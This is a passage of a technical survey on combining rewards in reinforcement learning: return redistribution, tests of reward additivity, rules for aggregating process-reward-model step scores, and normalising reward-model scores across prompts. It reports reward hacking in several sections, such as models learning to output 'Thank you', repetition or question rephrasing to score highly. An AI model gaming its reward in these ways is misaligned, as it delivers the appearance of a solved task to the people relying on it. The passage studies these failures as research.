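The program uses these scores only to decide which run is better, and a reward model then learns from the decisions. The automaton's state becomes part of the agent's state, so an ordinary sum of per-step rewards can work again. The method outperformed reward machines and temporal-logic methods in grids and continuous environments. It helps when the designer knows the right order but not the right numbers. It can't learn a preference that the automaton leaves out, such as not scratching the door.

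### Spreading a final return over the steps

Sometimes a reliable score for the whole run is available only at the end. *Return redistribution* divides this score among the steps, so that the agent learns sooner which actions helped. The best-known method is RUDDER, which Jose Arjona-Medina and colleagues introduced in 2019. A network predicts the final return from the run so far, and the reward for each step is the change in that prediction.

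Suppose a run ends with a return of 10. If the predicted return is 4 after the first step, rises to 9 when the agent picks up the key and reaches 10 when it opens the door, those three steps get rewards of 4, 5 and 1. Any remaining prediction error is added to the last step's reward, so the rewards always sum to the original return. Even very bad predictions therefore leave the optimal policies unchanged and only slow down learning.

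Because the prediction depends on the whole run so far, these rewards can reflect a bracket the robot picked up earlier. *Randomized return decomposition*, which Zhizhou Ren and colleagues published in 2022, instead learns rewards for each state and action that should sum to the return. This is simpler but again assumes additivity. With a matching pair of brackets worth 10, a single bracket worth nothing and each bolt worth 3, the best additive fit to the four possible runs is as follows.

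| First part, second part | True return | Best additive fit |
|---|---|---|
| Bracket, bracket | 10 | 7.5 |
| Bracket, bolt | 3 | 5.5 |
| Bolt, bracket | 3 | 5.5 |
| Bolt, bolt | 6 | 3.5 |

The fit always favours a bracket for the second part, even for a robot that has just picked up a bolt. (The fit assumes that all four runs are equally common and that the state doesn't record the first part.)

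Redistribution needs totals on a consistent scale, which people find hard to provide. In one test, Christiano and colleagues gave the network the true total for each clip and trained it to predict per-step rewards that added up to that total. On the robotics tasks this worked much worse than learning from comparisons, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. On video games, neither approach was consistently better. Redistribution therefore suits tasks with a built-in score, such as a game or an assembly job that either passes inspection or fails. A similar problem arises with *process reward models*, which score the steps of a piece of reasoning.

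### Checks that reveal a failing sum

Accuracy on ordinary held-out clips can be high even when the sum is wrong, because those clips may rarely contain the combinations that would reveal the error. A designer can test for this by creating clips with those combinations and keeping them out of training.

Recombining the halves of trajectories gives a version of the additivity axiom that one can test with videos. An experimenter finds two beginnings that lead to the same visible state and two endings that start from it, then makes all four clips. People compare the beginnings twice, once with each ending. If the reward is a sum, the log-odds of preferring one beginning to the other should be the same both times, because the shared ending cancels. For the furniture robot, people should prefer to start with a bracket if the second part is a bracket, and with a bolt if it is a bolt. No per-step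 reward can reproduce that reversal without a larger state.

The test needs a fair number of answers. If 73 out of 100 people prefer one beginning to the other when both are followed by the first ending, the log-odds are about 1, with a standard error of about 0.23. With 100 answers for the second ending as well, a difference of less than about 0.6 between the two log-odds could easily be chance.

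If a robot makes two round trips from its depot, swapping their order doesn't change which steps it takes. An undiscounted sum of per-step rewards is therefore the same for both orders, and predicts that people will choose each equally often. If people prefer the trip with urgent medicine to come first, a discount may be enough to explain it. If their preferred order depends on what the robot did earlier, the state needs to include that history.

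**Changing the ending or the length.** One test compares pairs that end in the same state with pairs that don't. Another compares clips that finish early with clips that continue. The pattern of errors suggests a repair.

| Where the summed model fails | Likely cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Even when both clips start and end in the same states | The past matters | Add memory to the state or the reward |
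| Only when the clips end in different states | People are looking ahead | Match the end states, or fit a forecast |
| Only when the clips have different lengths | The constant is wrong | Include steps after the end of the run |

To measure the failures, a designer can use the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*, which compares a reward's ranking of each pair with a person's. Without ties, it is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of pairs, so 85 agreements out of 100 give 0.7. The designer should calculate it separately for ordinary and recombined pairs, since a score of 0.7 on ordinary pairs and 0.1 on recombined pairs would suggest that the failures come from summing per-step rewards. Asking some people the same question twice shows how consistent their answers are, and therefore how high a score to expect.

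Muslimani and colleagues tested whether the coefficient helps people who write rewards by hand. Eleven practitioners adjusted eight weights in the reward for a simulated lunar lander. All of them saw the return of each example clip, and six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on those six people's final rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts, compared with 20% for the other five. The groups were tiny, but calculating the coefficient takes little computation because it doesn't require training an agent.

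None of these checks shows whether the reward handles risk correctly. Every clip is a single run that has already happened, so people comparing clips never choose between lottery A, which pays at both steps or neither, and lottery B, which always pays at exactly one. To test that preference, the designer has to show people two sets of equally likely runs and ask which set they would rather draw a random run from.

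## Combining scores for the steps of a language model's reasoning

A language model usually solves a maths problem by writing out its reasoning step by step. A process reward model (PRM) scores each step. To pick the best of several solutions, or to train the language model, an engineer has to combine the step scores into a single number. The engineer can add them, but whether this works depends on what the scores mean.

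### Training a process reward model

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) released PRM800K, a widely used training set with 800,000 step labels for 75,000 solutions. A version of GPT-4 wrote the solutions to competition problems, and people labelled each step positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first mistake. The PRM is a language model that reads the problem and the solution up to the end of a step, then predicts that step's label. The step's score is the probability the PRM gives to "positive".

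Human labels are expensive, so many PRMs learn from *Monte Carlo* labels. A language model writes several endings for each beginning of a solution, and the label is the share of endings that reach the right answer. If 6 of 8 endings succeed, the label is 0.75. This label measures how likely the model is to succeed from that point on, rather than whether the step itself is correct. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this makes it hard to locate the actual mistake. A correct step in a hard problem may get a low label, and a wrong step may get a high one if the model often recovers.

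### What each rule assumes

Suppose solution A has five steps, each scoring 0.9, and solution B has ten steps, nine scoring 0.95 and one scoring 0.1.

| Rule | A | B | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 4.5 | 8.65 | Good steps make up for bad ones, and every extra step helps |
| Mean | 0.90 | 0.87 | Good steps make up for bad ones, but length doesn't matter |
| Product | 0.59 | 0.06 | One wrong step ruins the solution, and every step adds risk |
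| Geometric mean | 0.90 | 0.76 | As for the product, but length shouldn't count |
| Minimum | 0.90 | 0.10 | Only the weakest step matters |
| Last step | 0.90 | 0.95 | The last score already reflects everything before it |

(The last row assumes that B's bad step comes earlier.)

The flawed solution has a much higher sum. If each score is the probability that a step is correct, the sum is the expected number of correct steps, which is a sensible way to mark an exam with separate questions but not a proof. The mean ranks the two solutions correctly only because B is short. If B had 18 steps, with all but one at 0.95, its mean would be higher than A's. With 42 such steps, its geometric mean would be higher too.

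Multiplying the step scores is the right rule if a solution is correct only when every step is correct. The probability that all steps are correct is the probability that the first is correct, times the probability that the second is correct given that the first is, and so on. Errors don't have to be independent, but each score has to be the probability that its step is correct given that all earlier steps are. Scores learned from PRM800K roughly meet this condition, because the labellers stopped at the first mistake.

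*Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) formally states the underlying assumption that the answer is right if and only if every step is correct. This is an idealisation, since language models sometimes reach the right answer through flawed reasoning.

If every other step is correct whenever the lowest-scoring step is, the minimum score equals the probability that the whole solution is correct. Otherwise, the minimum is too high for long solutions. Twenty steps that each score 0.9 have a minimum of 0.9 but a product of 0.12. The product, however, depends on how the solution is divided into steps. If an engineer splits a step that scores 0.9 into two steps that each score 0.9, the product falls by a tenth although the reasoning is the same.

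Taking logarithms turns a product into a sum. The logs of the step scores add up to −0.53 for A and −2.76 for B, so A ranks higher. In the plain sum, the drop from 0.95 to 0.1 loses 0.85, which one more good step makes up for. On the log scale, a step at 0.1 lowers the total as much as 22 steps at 0.9, and no later step can raise it again.

Log rewards are never positive, so in training an empty solution gets the highest possible total unless the final answer also earns a reward. They also make the model risk-averse. Suppose one model always writes solutions with a 50% chance of being right, while another writes solutions with a 90% or a 20% chance equally often. The second is right more often, but its average log reward is −0.86, compared with −0.69 for the first.

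In principle, the method of Nägele and colleagues can turn any of these rules into step rewards, with the text so far serving as the memory it needs. The choice of rule then depends on which rewards still work when the scores contain errors.

### Choosing among finished solutions

The simplest use of a PRM is *best-of-N* selection, in which a language model writes N solutions and the engineer keeps the one with the highest combined score. Lightman and colleagues tried this with 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems. Choosing by the product of the step scores gave a correct answer for 78.2% of problems, and choosing by the minimum gave one for 77.6%, a difference of three problems. When they counted neutral steps as negative, the minimum did slightly better.

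Whether the rule fits the type of score matters more. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports that with Monte Carlo labels, the last score works significantly better than the product or the minimum. With labels from people or a language model acting as judge, the opposite is true. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) had found much the same. The product does worse with Monte Carlo labels because the estimate at the last step already takes the earlier steps into account, so multiplying the estimates counts the same doubt repeatedly. If the chance of success is 0.5 after each of five steps, the product is about 0.03.

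The rule for combining scores should also fit the kind of fault. *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy* (2024) scores steps separately for validity and redundancy. The minimum was clearly better than either average for validity, but the averages were slightly better than taking the worst step for redundancy. The paper suggests that averaging reduced the noise in the redundancy scores. A simpler explanation is that each redundant step wastes some of the reader's time and the wasted time adds up, whereas an invalid step breaks the argument.

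Developers in 2026 still use several rules to combine step scores. For questions about images, *Grounding the Score* (2026) uses the geometric mean, which was best or nearly best across its benchmarks. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) uses the last step's score after finding it marginally better than the product. *PRISM* (2026) uses the share of correct steps, but only to rank solutions whose final answers got the same verdict from the verifier. A solution scores below 0.3 if the verifier rejects its answer and at least 0.5 if the verifier accepts it, so good steps can't make up for a rejected answer.

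Rules with similar accuracy can respond differently when a step is deleted. In *StrictPRMBench*, Zheng (2026) used pools of 32 solutions, deleted one step from a solution and replaced another candidate in the pool with the shortened copy. Averaged over seven PRMs and two benchmarks, the selected solution changed 9.6 percentage points more often under the product than under the geometric mean. The gap was 10.1 points for the minimum and 12.7 for the last step. This makes sense because removing any step with a score below 1 raises the product unless the remaining scores fall.

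The effect was only one or two points for a PRM from Alibaba's Qwen family, whose developers documented using the product of the step scores. With this PRM, on Zheng's unedited pools for one benchmark, the product and the geometric mean each selected solutions with correct answers to 447 of 500 problems, although they selected different solutions to 121 problems. An engineer who only needs the right answer can therefore use either, but the product can favour solutions that skip steps, which is a reason to avoid it if someone will read the reasoning.

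### "Stop Summation"

Training is less forgiving than selection, because the language model learns to write whatever scores well. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, point out a mismatch. Engineers often choose between solutions by their weakest step, but standard reinforcement learning adds up the step rewards. Their method, PURE, trains on the minimum instead. (*Let's Reinforce Step by Step* (2023) had already tried rewarding whole solutions by their average, product, largest or smallest step score.)

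If step $w$ has the lowest reward in a solution of $n$ steps, PURE defines the return from step $t$ as

$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w,\\ 0 & \text{if } t > w.\end{cases}$$

Every step up to the worst one gets the worst step's reward, because it helped lead there. Later steps get nothing, because they don't affect the minimum. To avoid rewriting the training code, Cheng and colleagues multiply each reward by a weight:

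$$r_i^* = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i.$$

The lowest reward gets the largest weight, and that weight approaches 1 as the temperature $T$ approaches 0. In this limit, the undiscounted sum of the new rewards equals the minimum of the old ones. The code still adds up rewards, despite the paper's title.

Suppose a solution has two planning steps and then a wrong calculation. This PRM's rewards can be negative.

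| | Plan | Plan | Wrong calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.7 | 0.7 | −0.6 |
| Plain sum from here on | 0.8 | 0.1 | −0.6 |
| New reward, with $T = 0.1$ | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.6 |
| Sum of new rewards from here on | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 |

If we ignore comparisons with other solutions, the plain sum makes planning more likely and calculating less likely, so the model can learn to plan without solving the problem. Cheng and colleagues show this in a real training example with three thinking steps and six solution steps. The sum made the thinking steps more likely and the wrong solution steps less likely, while the minimum made every step less likely, especially the first wrong one.

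They first trained a PRM on PRM800K, starting from the language model Qwen2.5-Math-7B. It scored 57.5 on ProcessBench, which tests whether a PRM can find the first mistake in a solution; the previous best was 56.5. They then used the PRM to train three Qwen2.5 models on about 8,000 competition problems, with eight solutions per problem in each update. For comparison, they trained models whose only reward was 1 for a correct final answer. A third version combined the two rewards, with final answers checked for only a tenth of the problems.

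With the plain sum, training collapsed at step 25, with or without checked answers. By step 80, the average score on five benchmarks had dropped to around 30%, below the 39.5% that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored before training. With the minimum, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps. The final averages were as follows:

| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
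| None (before training) | 38.6 | 39.5 | 33.5 |
| PRM only, with the minimum | 45.6 | 49.3 | 40.3 |
| Checked answers only | 43.8 | 48.3 | 40.6 |
| PRM with the minimum, plus some checked answers | 47.6 | 53.3 | 43.3 |

Training with the PRM needed about 30% as many steps as training on checked answers to reach the same accuracy. The best result, 53.3, is weaker than it looks because it depends heavily on one small contest, AMC23, where the combined reward led to a score of 82.5 and the other two rewards to 60. On the other four benchmarks, the average was about 46 for the combined reward and 45 for checked answers alone. Cheng and colleagues also report the best saved version from each training run, which tends to overstate the performance of all the trained models.

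The collapse is good evidence against adding up raw PRM scores, but weaker evidence that the minimum is the right alternative. The total of 20 rewards can be 20 times as large as any one of them, and Cheng and colleagues think this wider range makes training unstable. Their experiments compare the minimum only with the plain sum, so the mean, which has the same range as the minimum, might have prevented the collapse too. *rePIRL* (2026) uses the average step reward instead of the total when it trains its PRM, to limit reward hacking.

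### Failures that remained

When the PRM was the only source of reward, training with the minimum eventually failed too. At about step 270, the PRM's rewards kept rising while the share of correct answers dropped sharply. The model had learned to write "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every run that relied on the PRM alone.

They attribute this to the PRM's design. It scores each step using only the text up to that point, so it gives a harmless sentence a high score even when nothing follows. Taking the minimum of the step scores also contributes, because adding a step can never raise the minimum. A model that has found one sentence with a reward of 0.9 has nothing to gain from attempting the problem. Checking the answers to a tenth of the problems stopped this behaviour, presumably because a response like "Thank you" always fails the check.

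Another failure came from the *baseline*, the average that training subtracts to decide whether a solution did better than expected. When Cheng and colleagues calculated the baseline per step, training penalised solutions with more steps, so the model stopped writing the blank lines that separate steps and put everything into one step. Calculating the baseline per token, or word fragment, fixed this.

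In a run with checked answers and doubled PRM rewards, training collapsed at step 365. Many long, very repetitive solutions had received full marks for their final answers, and within five updates the model had learned to repeat itself. The PRM's training data had no examples of such repetition, so the PRM didn't penalise it, and no rule for combining the PRM's scores could have corrected this.

### A softer minimum

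Jia and colleagues apply the weakest-link idea to training the PRM itself, using only labels for final answers. Their PRM predicts, after each step, the probability that the solution already contains an error. They combine these probabilities in an average that gives more weight to higher ones, much like PURE's weighting. When they used the plain maximum instead, the PRM learned to make a useful prediction only after the last step, which is enough to judge the whole solution but not to find the mistake.

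The version they tested most is far from a strict weakest-link rule. They set the temperature to 1, and since the probabilities lie between 0 and 1, no step can get more than about 2.7 times the weight of another. If the error probability is 0.05 for each of the first five steps and 0.9 for each of the last five, their formula gives 0.65, compared with a mean of 0.48 and a maximum of 0.9.

This PRM averaged 40.2 on ProcessBench, slightly ahead of the next best method without human step labels (38.1) but far below the PRM that Cheng and colleagues trained on human labels (57.5). In best-of-N selection, the first PRM averaged 55.2%, compared with 54.2% for the next best. In a separate comparison using human-labelled data, a temperature of 0.2 worked best, which brings the formula much closer to the maximum. How strict the rule should be therefore seems to depend on the data.

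### Adding up progress

A sum works well when each reward is a *change* in something. Suppose the chance of reaching the right answer is 0.3 at the start, then 0.5, 0.5, 0.4 and 1 after successive steps. The rewards are 0.2, 0, −0.1 and 0.6, and they add up to 0.7, the final chance minus the initial one. The intermediate chances cancel, as they did when the reward was the change in utility. A step that only restates the question gets a reward of 0 because it leaves the chance unchanged. If an engineer added up the chances themselves, each restatement at a chance of 0.5 would add another 0.5 to the total.

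All solutions to the same problem start with the same estimated chance of success, so ranking them by total progress is the same as ranking them by their last score. Using the last score is the rule that works best with Monte Carlo labels.

But if the total depends only on the two ends, it isn't obvious what the intermediate rewards add. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) show that measuring progress by the chance that the model being trained will succeed leads to exactly the same training updates as rewarding only the final answer. They instead measure progress by the chance that a different model, the *prover*, would succeed from each point.

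The prover must be neither too weak nor too strong. Suppose a step raises the original model's chance of success from 0.1 to 0.3. For a prover that makes four attempts and keeps the best one, the same step would raise the chance from 0.34 to 0.76, so the step's progress would be 0.42 instead of 0.2. With 32 attempts, the prover would succeed almost every time with or without the step, and the progress would shrink to 0.03.

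Setlur and colleagues also reward each step for its own progress and not for that of later steps, in addition to giving it credit for the final outcome. If they had added the progress of all later steps, the sum of the progress would have been the final outcome minus the prover's chance of success before the step. The step can't change that chance, so the extra reward would only have repeated the credit for the outcome. The method works partly because it doesn't add up progress over the rest of the solution.

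In reinforcement learning on two Gemma models, this reward raised accuracy by more than 6 percentage points over a reward for final answers alone, and training needed only a fifth to a sixth as many samples. A small model was the best prover, even for a larger model. But when the reward was a strong prover's chance of success instead of the change in it, the trained models only rephrased the question. This earned a high reward because the prover could solve the problem from there.

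### Implicit rewards from log-probabilities

*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) obtains step rewards from whole solutions that are labelled only as right or wrong. It defines the score of a solution $y$ as a multiple of

$$\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = \sum_t \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})},$$

where $\pi$ is the language model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference model and $y_t$ is the token at position $t$. Training adjusts $\pi$ until the score predicts whether the solution is right. If $\pi$ gives a step a probability of 0.2 and the reference gives it 0.1, the step's reward is log 2, or 0.69. The sum is exact because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

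Using the sum therefore requires no assumption about how errors combine, but it doesn't guarantee that each term measures the quality of its step. Many ways of dividing the total among the steps fit the same labels, as with the robot that always reached for the cup before grasping it. In the tests by Jia and colleagues, a PRM of this kind averaged 32.5 on ProcessBench with the larger of two base models, and in best-of-N selection it did slightly worse than taking the most common answer. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) found that scoring only the tokens of the current step, instead of everything up to that point, located errors better, raising the original method's average from 23.8 to 25.4.

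Implicit rewards have worked better in training. In the comparison by Cheng and colleagues, a model that other researchers trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B with implicit rewards and checked answers averaged 48.9, while PURE with the PRM alone averaged 49.3.

### Agents that act over many turns

*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) explains that log-ratios don't recover the reward exactly when chance affects what happens next, as it does for an agent that uses apps or searches the web. The terms for the value of each state cancel in the sum when the next state is certain, but some of them remain when it is random. Suppose a search is equally likely to return a useful page, which leaves the agent in a state worth 0.8, or a useless page, which leaves it in a state worth 0.2. The log-ratio for the search can reflect only the average, 0.5, because the agent chose the search before seeing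 the result. The total therefore leaves out the effect of luck on the true reward, which may be an advantage when judging the agent's decisions.

Many agents work on tasks with automatic checks, which avoid the need for a PRM. *ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) runs all of a task's checks after every turn and rewards the change in the share that pass. For example, if a user asks for an earlier wake-up alarm and for two other alarms to be turned off, there are three checks. An agent that changes the time and turns off one alarm passes two of them. *ProCredit* multiplies progress by 0.5 and adds 1 for complete success, so this attempt scores 0.33 and a perfect one scores 1.5. A failed attempt therefore always scores less than a successful one.

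They trained three sizes of Qwen3.5 model on AppWorld, a set of tasks involving several apps, and measured the share of test tasks completed.

| Reward | 4B | 9B | 35B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final success only | 66.3 | 72.8 | 75.0 |
| Final success and final progress, shared by all turns | 65.4 | 74.8 | 76.4 |
| The same total, with progress credited turn by turn | 71.5 | 78.2 | 78.7 |
| Turn by turn, with a discount factor of 0.95 | 68.5 | 68.2 | 65.1 |

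The second and third rows score any given complete attempt identically, so they express the same goal. In the third row, the credit for a turn also depends on the progress still to come, which is the final progress minus the progress before that turn. The progress before the turn doesn't depend on what the agent does next, so subtracting it shouldn't, on average, change which behaviour training favours. The improvement presumably comes from less noisy credit. It was smaller for larger models, and the best of the other methods that rewarded only final success reached 78.5 with the 35B model.

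The discount did more damage than any other change they tested. In an attempt with 20 turns, a factor of 0.95 reduces the first turn's credit for final success to 38%, so agents learned to finish sooner and failed more of the harder tasks. A discount also stops gains and losses from cancelling. An agent that passes a check and then undoes it gains a little each time, because the loss comes one turn later and counts only 95% as much.

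When no checks exist, *TRACE* (2026) measures progress by the gap between the log-probability of the right answer and zero. Its reward for a turn is the logarithm of the ratio of the old gap to the new one, so halving the gap earns 0.69, whether it falls from 4 to 2 or from 2 to 1. Going from 4 to 1 earns a total of 1.39 in one turn or two, so an agent can't earn more by taking extra turns to make the same progress. If the reward were instead the share of the gap that a turn closes, going from 4 to 1 would earn 0.75 in one turn but a total of 1 if the agent stopped at 2 on the way.

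## Averaging a reward model's scores across prompts

Step scores only have to be comparable within one problem. When an engineer trains a language model on many prompts, the scores also have to be comparable between prompts, because training maximises

$$J(\pi) = \sum_x p(x) \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x, y),$$

where $p(x)$ is the share of prompt $x$ in the training set, $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the language model gives answer $y$, and $r(x,y)$ is a reward model's score for the whole answer. Each prompt is a scenario, so this is the sum across scenarios. (Engineers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model.)

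The scores usually come from a Bradley–Terry model fitted to raters' choices between two answers to the same prompt. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats this as the standard method. Raters don't compare answers to different prompts.

### A constant for each prompt, but one scale for all

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, apply the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms to preferences between language models. The result is a sum over prompts like the one above, with a reward that may differ by prompt, as utility could differ by scenario in Savage's setting. They also prove that two rewards represent the same preferences between models exactly when

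$$r_1(x,y) = a\, r_2(x,y) + b(x), \qquad a > 0.$$

Each prompt can have its own constant $b(x)$, but all prompts must share the scale $a$.

Suppose a spelling prompt and a medical prompt are equally common. The worse answer to each scores 0, and the better answer scores 1 for spelling and 3 for medicine.

| Reward | Better spelling answer only | Better medical answer only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
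| Original | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Add 10 to all spelling scores | 5.5 | 6.5 | 7 |
| Multiply spelling scores by 5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4 |

Adding a constant raises every model's average by the same amount. Multiplying the spelling scores reverses the order of the first two models, but a model that gives the better answer to both prompts is still the best. The scale of the scores therefore matters when a model can't give the better answer to every prompt, for instance because it is too small or training ends too soon.

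Such trade-offs seem common. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 held-out examples while training a model directly on comparisons. The average loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than at the start. Some of those increases may be noise.

The constants do matter when an engineer uses scores to filter data. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) trained some reward models to match both the rating differences within each prompt and the prompt's average rating, and others to match only the differences. They then pooled the answers to many prompts and kept the top 30% by score. At the larger of two model sizes, the models trained only on differences correctly ordered slightly more pairs of answers within a prompt (76.1% against 75.3%), but the answers they selected had a mean rating 0.12 points lower on a scale from 0 to 4.

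In another test, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski took each answer's score and subtracted the average score of a set of reference answers to the same prompt. This left the order within every prompt unchanged but lowered the mean rating of the selected answers by 0.07 to 0.33 points for six open reward models. The same subtraction does no harm in training on raw scores, where only the differences between answers to the same prompt matter. Accuracy on comparisons within prompts is therefore weak evidence of whether a reward model is fit for filtering.

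### Agreement is not importance

If 99% of raters prefer one answer to a trivial prompt, the Bradley–Terry gap between the two answers is log(0.99/0.01) = 4.6. If 73% prefer one answer to a medical prompt, the gap is log(0.73/0.27) = 1.0. When the prompts are equally common and training can improve the answer to only one of them, switching to the better answer raises the average score by 2.3 for the trivial prompt and 0.5 for the medical one. The average would still rise if training gave up the better medical answer entirely to make the better trivial answer 22 percentage points more likely.

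As with the video clips, these gaps may mostly reflect how easily raters can see the difference. Raters easily notice a spelling mistake, but few can tell which of two confident medical answers is wrong. Whitfill and Slocum point out that raters could also be nearly unanimous about both a typo and dangerous medical advice, and the model would then give both the same gap.

They prove that no method can fix this using only comparisons within prompts. Two designers may agree on which answer to each prompt is better but disagree on which prompts matter more. If one candidate model does better on spelling and another on medicine, the designers want different models even though their comparisons are identical. An algorithm given only those comparisons must choose the same model for both and so disappoint one of them.

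The simplest fix is for the designer to set the weights, either by including more medical prompts or by rescaling their scores, as with the emergencies in the simulated robot runs. But a designer who wants the medical improvement to count 100 times as much as the trivial one must multiply the medical scores by about 460, because the trivial gap is 4.6 times as large as the medical one.

Whitfill and Slocum instead asked people how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. Five labellers gave more than 25,000 such amounts and reported that this took 6–10% longer than a plain comparison. One labeller valued replacing an error message with a real answer about data structures at 6.34. Replacing a chatty explanation of "nuclear family" with a more formal one was valued at only 0.13.

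In one experiment, labellers also chose between two models that differed on three prompts. An objective based on willingness to pay picked the model they preferred in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for an objective based on comparisons alone. In full training runs, the two methods gave the preferred answer about equally often (51.6% and 51.1%). When Whitfill and Slocum weighted the test cases by willingness to pay, the gap widened to 56.7% and 52.8%. The willingness-to-pay method did worse on cases that differed only in style, which is the trade-off it should make.

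The choice between whole models is better evidence than the weighted test, which favors a method trained on the same kind of label that the test uses. The payments were also hypothetical, and Whitfill and Slocum put them on one scale by dividing each labeller's amounts by their standard deviation, which assumes that each labeller saw improvements with about the same spread in importance.

### Bending the score at a reference answer

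Raw Bradley–Terry scores have no upper limit. If one answer beats a good reference answer 99% of the time and another beats it 99.9% of the time, their scores differ by 2.3, the same gap as between answers that win 50% and 91% of the time. A reader would barely notice the difference between the 99% and 99.9% answers. Yet with a standard penalty of strength 1 for moving away from the starting model, training on raw scores multiplies the odds of the 99.9% answer relative to the 99% answer by 10.

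Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, replace the score with

$$u(x,y) = \log \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r_{\text{ref}}(x)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

This is the logarithm of the probability that the answer beats the reference. Well below the reference, $u$ rises almost one for one with the score. Above it, $u$ quickly levels off, and the factor of 10 becomes 1.01. The objective is still an average over prompts, but each answer's contribution changes, so training concentrates on prompts where the answers are still poor.

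The constants matter when the transform is curved. If the formula didn't subtract the reference score, adding 5 to every score on one prompt would push all its answers onto the flat part of the curve. Wang and colleagues tested the subtraction and the curve separately. Subtracting the reference score without the curve made no difference, as the theory predicts, and using the curve without the subtraction gave worse results than using raw scores.

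They trained a small PaLM 2 model for either helpfulness or harmlessness. For helpfulness, the reference was an estimate of the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores on each prompt. For harmlessness, it was the score of a variation on "I can't answer that". Two larger models judged the results of training on the transformed score to be better than those of training on the raw score at every distance from the starting model. The models trained on the transformed score also relied less on tricks that the reward model scored highly, such as formatting answers as lists or telling people to consult a professional.

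The transform also changes how scores for different qualities add up. Suppose one answer has a 90% chance of beating the reference on helpfulness and a 90% chance on harmlessness, while another has chances of 45% and 99%. The raw scores add up to 4.4 for both answers. If the judgements are independent, the transformed scores add up to the logarithm of the chance of winning on both qualities, which is 81% for the first answer and 45% for the second. When Wang and colleagues picked the best of up to 191 answers, the sum of transformed scores worked better than the best weighted sum of raw scores.

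But the transform doesn't tell training how much is at stake, and the choice of reference affects the weights:

| Gain from the better answer | Trivial prompt | Medical prompt | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 4.6 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| Transformed, with the worse answer as reference | 0.68 | 0.38 | 1.8 |
| Transformed, with the better answer as reference | 3.9 | 0.62 | 6.3 |

Wang and colleagues recommend a good answer as the reference, which in this example makes the trivial prompt count for even more.

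Limiting high scores also helps because they are often wrong. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) found that a reward model's preference scores tracked an outside judge's verdicts up to about 0.8 and became less reliable above that. Its bounded transform kept training steady on Llama3.1-8B, where raw scores led to reward hacking and then collapse, but had little effect on Qwen3-4B. A bounded score is therefore best treated mainly as protection against the reward model's errors.

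### Dividing by the spread within each prompt

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a popular algorithm for training reasoning models. It samples a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's mean score from each answer's score, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's scores. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes such normalisation as common in language-model training.

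Subtracting the mean doesn't change the objective. Dividing by the standard deviation rescales each prompt separately, which changes the weights in the sum over prompts. With two answers per prompt, the normalised scores are always +1 and −1, however far apart the raw scores were. The trivial and medical prompts then count equally, which is better than 4.6 to 1, but a prompt whose two scores differ by 0.01 because of noise counts just as much. In larger groups, as *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) notes, scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 can be nearly the same after normalisation as scores of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55.

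Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, criticised dividing by the standard deviation for problems with right-or-wrong answers. The standard deviation is small when nearly all answers to a question are right or nearly all are wrong, so dividing by it gives very easy and very hard questions extra weight. They called this a "question-level difficulty bias" and proposed Dr. GRPO, which leaves the division out.

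Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that several algorithms in this setting each maximise the average of an increasing function $h(p_x)$, where $p_x$ is the chance of a correct answer to prompt $x$. Without the division, $h(p) = p$. For GRPO with large groups, $h(p)$ is close to $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$. Training only on the correct samples, averaged within each prompt, gives roughly $\log p$. The table also includes $1-(1-p)^8$, the chance that at least one of eight answers is correct.

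| Change in the chance of success | Plain average | GRPO | Correct samples only | Best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 to 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.36 | 1.61 | 0.42 |
| 0.50 to 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.003 |
| 0.90 to 0.98 | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.00 |

If training can make only one of these changes, the middle one raises the plain average most. Either of the others raises GRPO's objective almost twice as much as the middle one does. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these functions to the plain average. They add that the choice of function doesn't affect the best policy if there is only one prompt, or if the model is capable enough to answer every prompt correctly.

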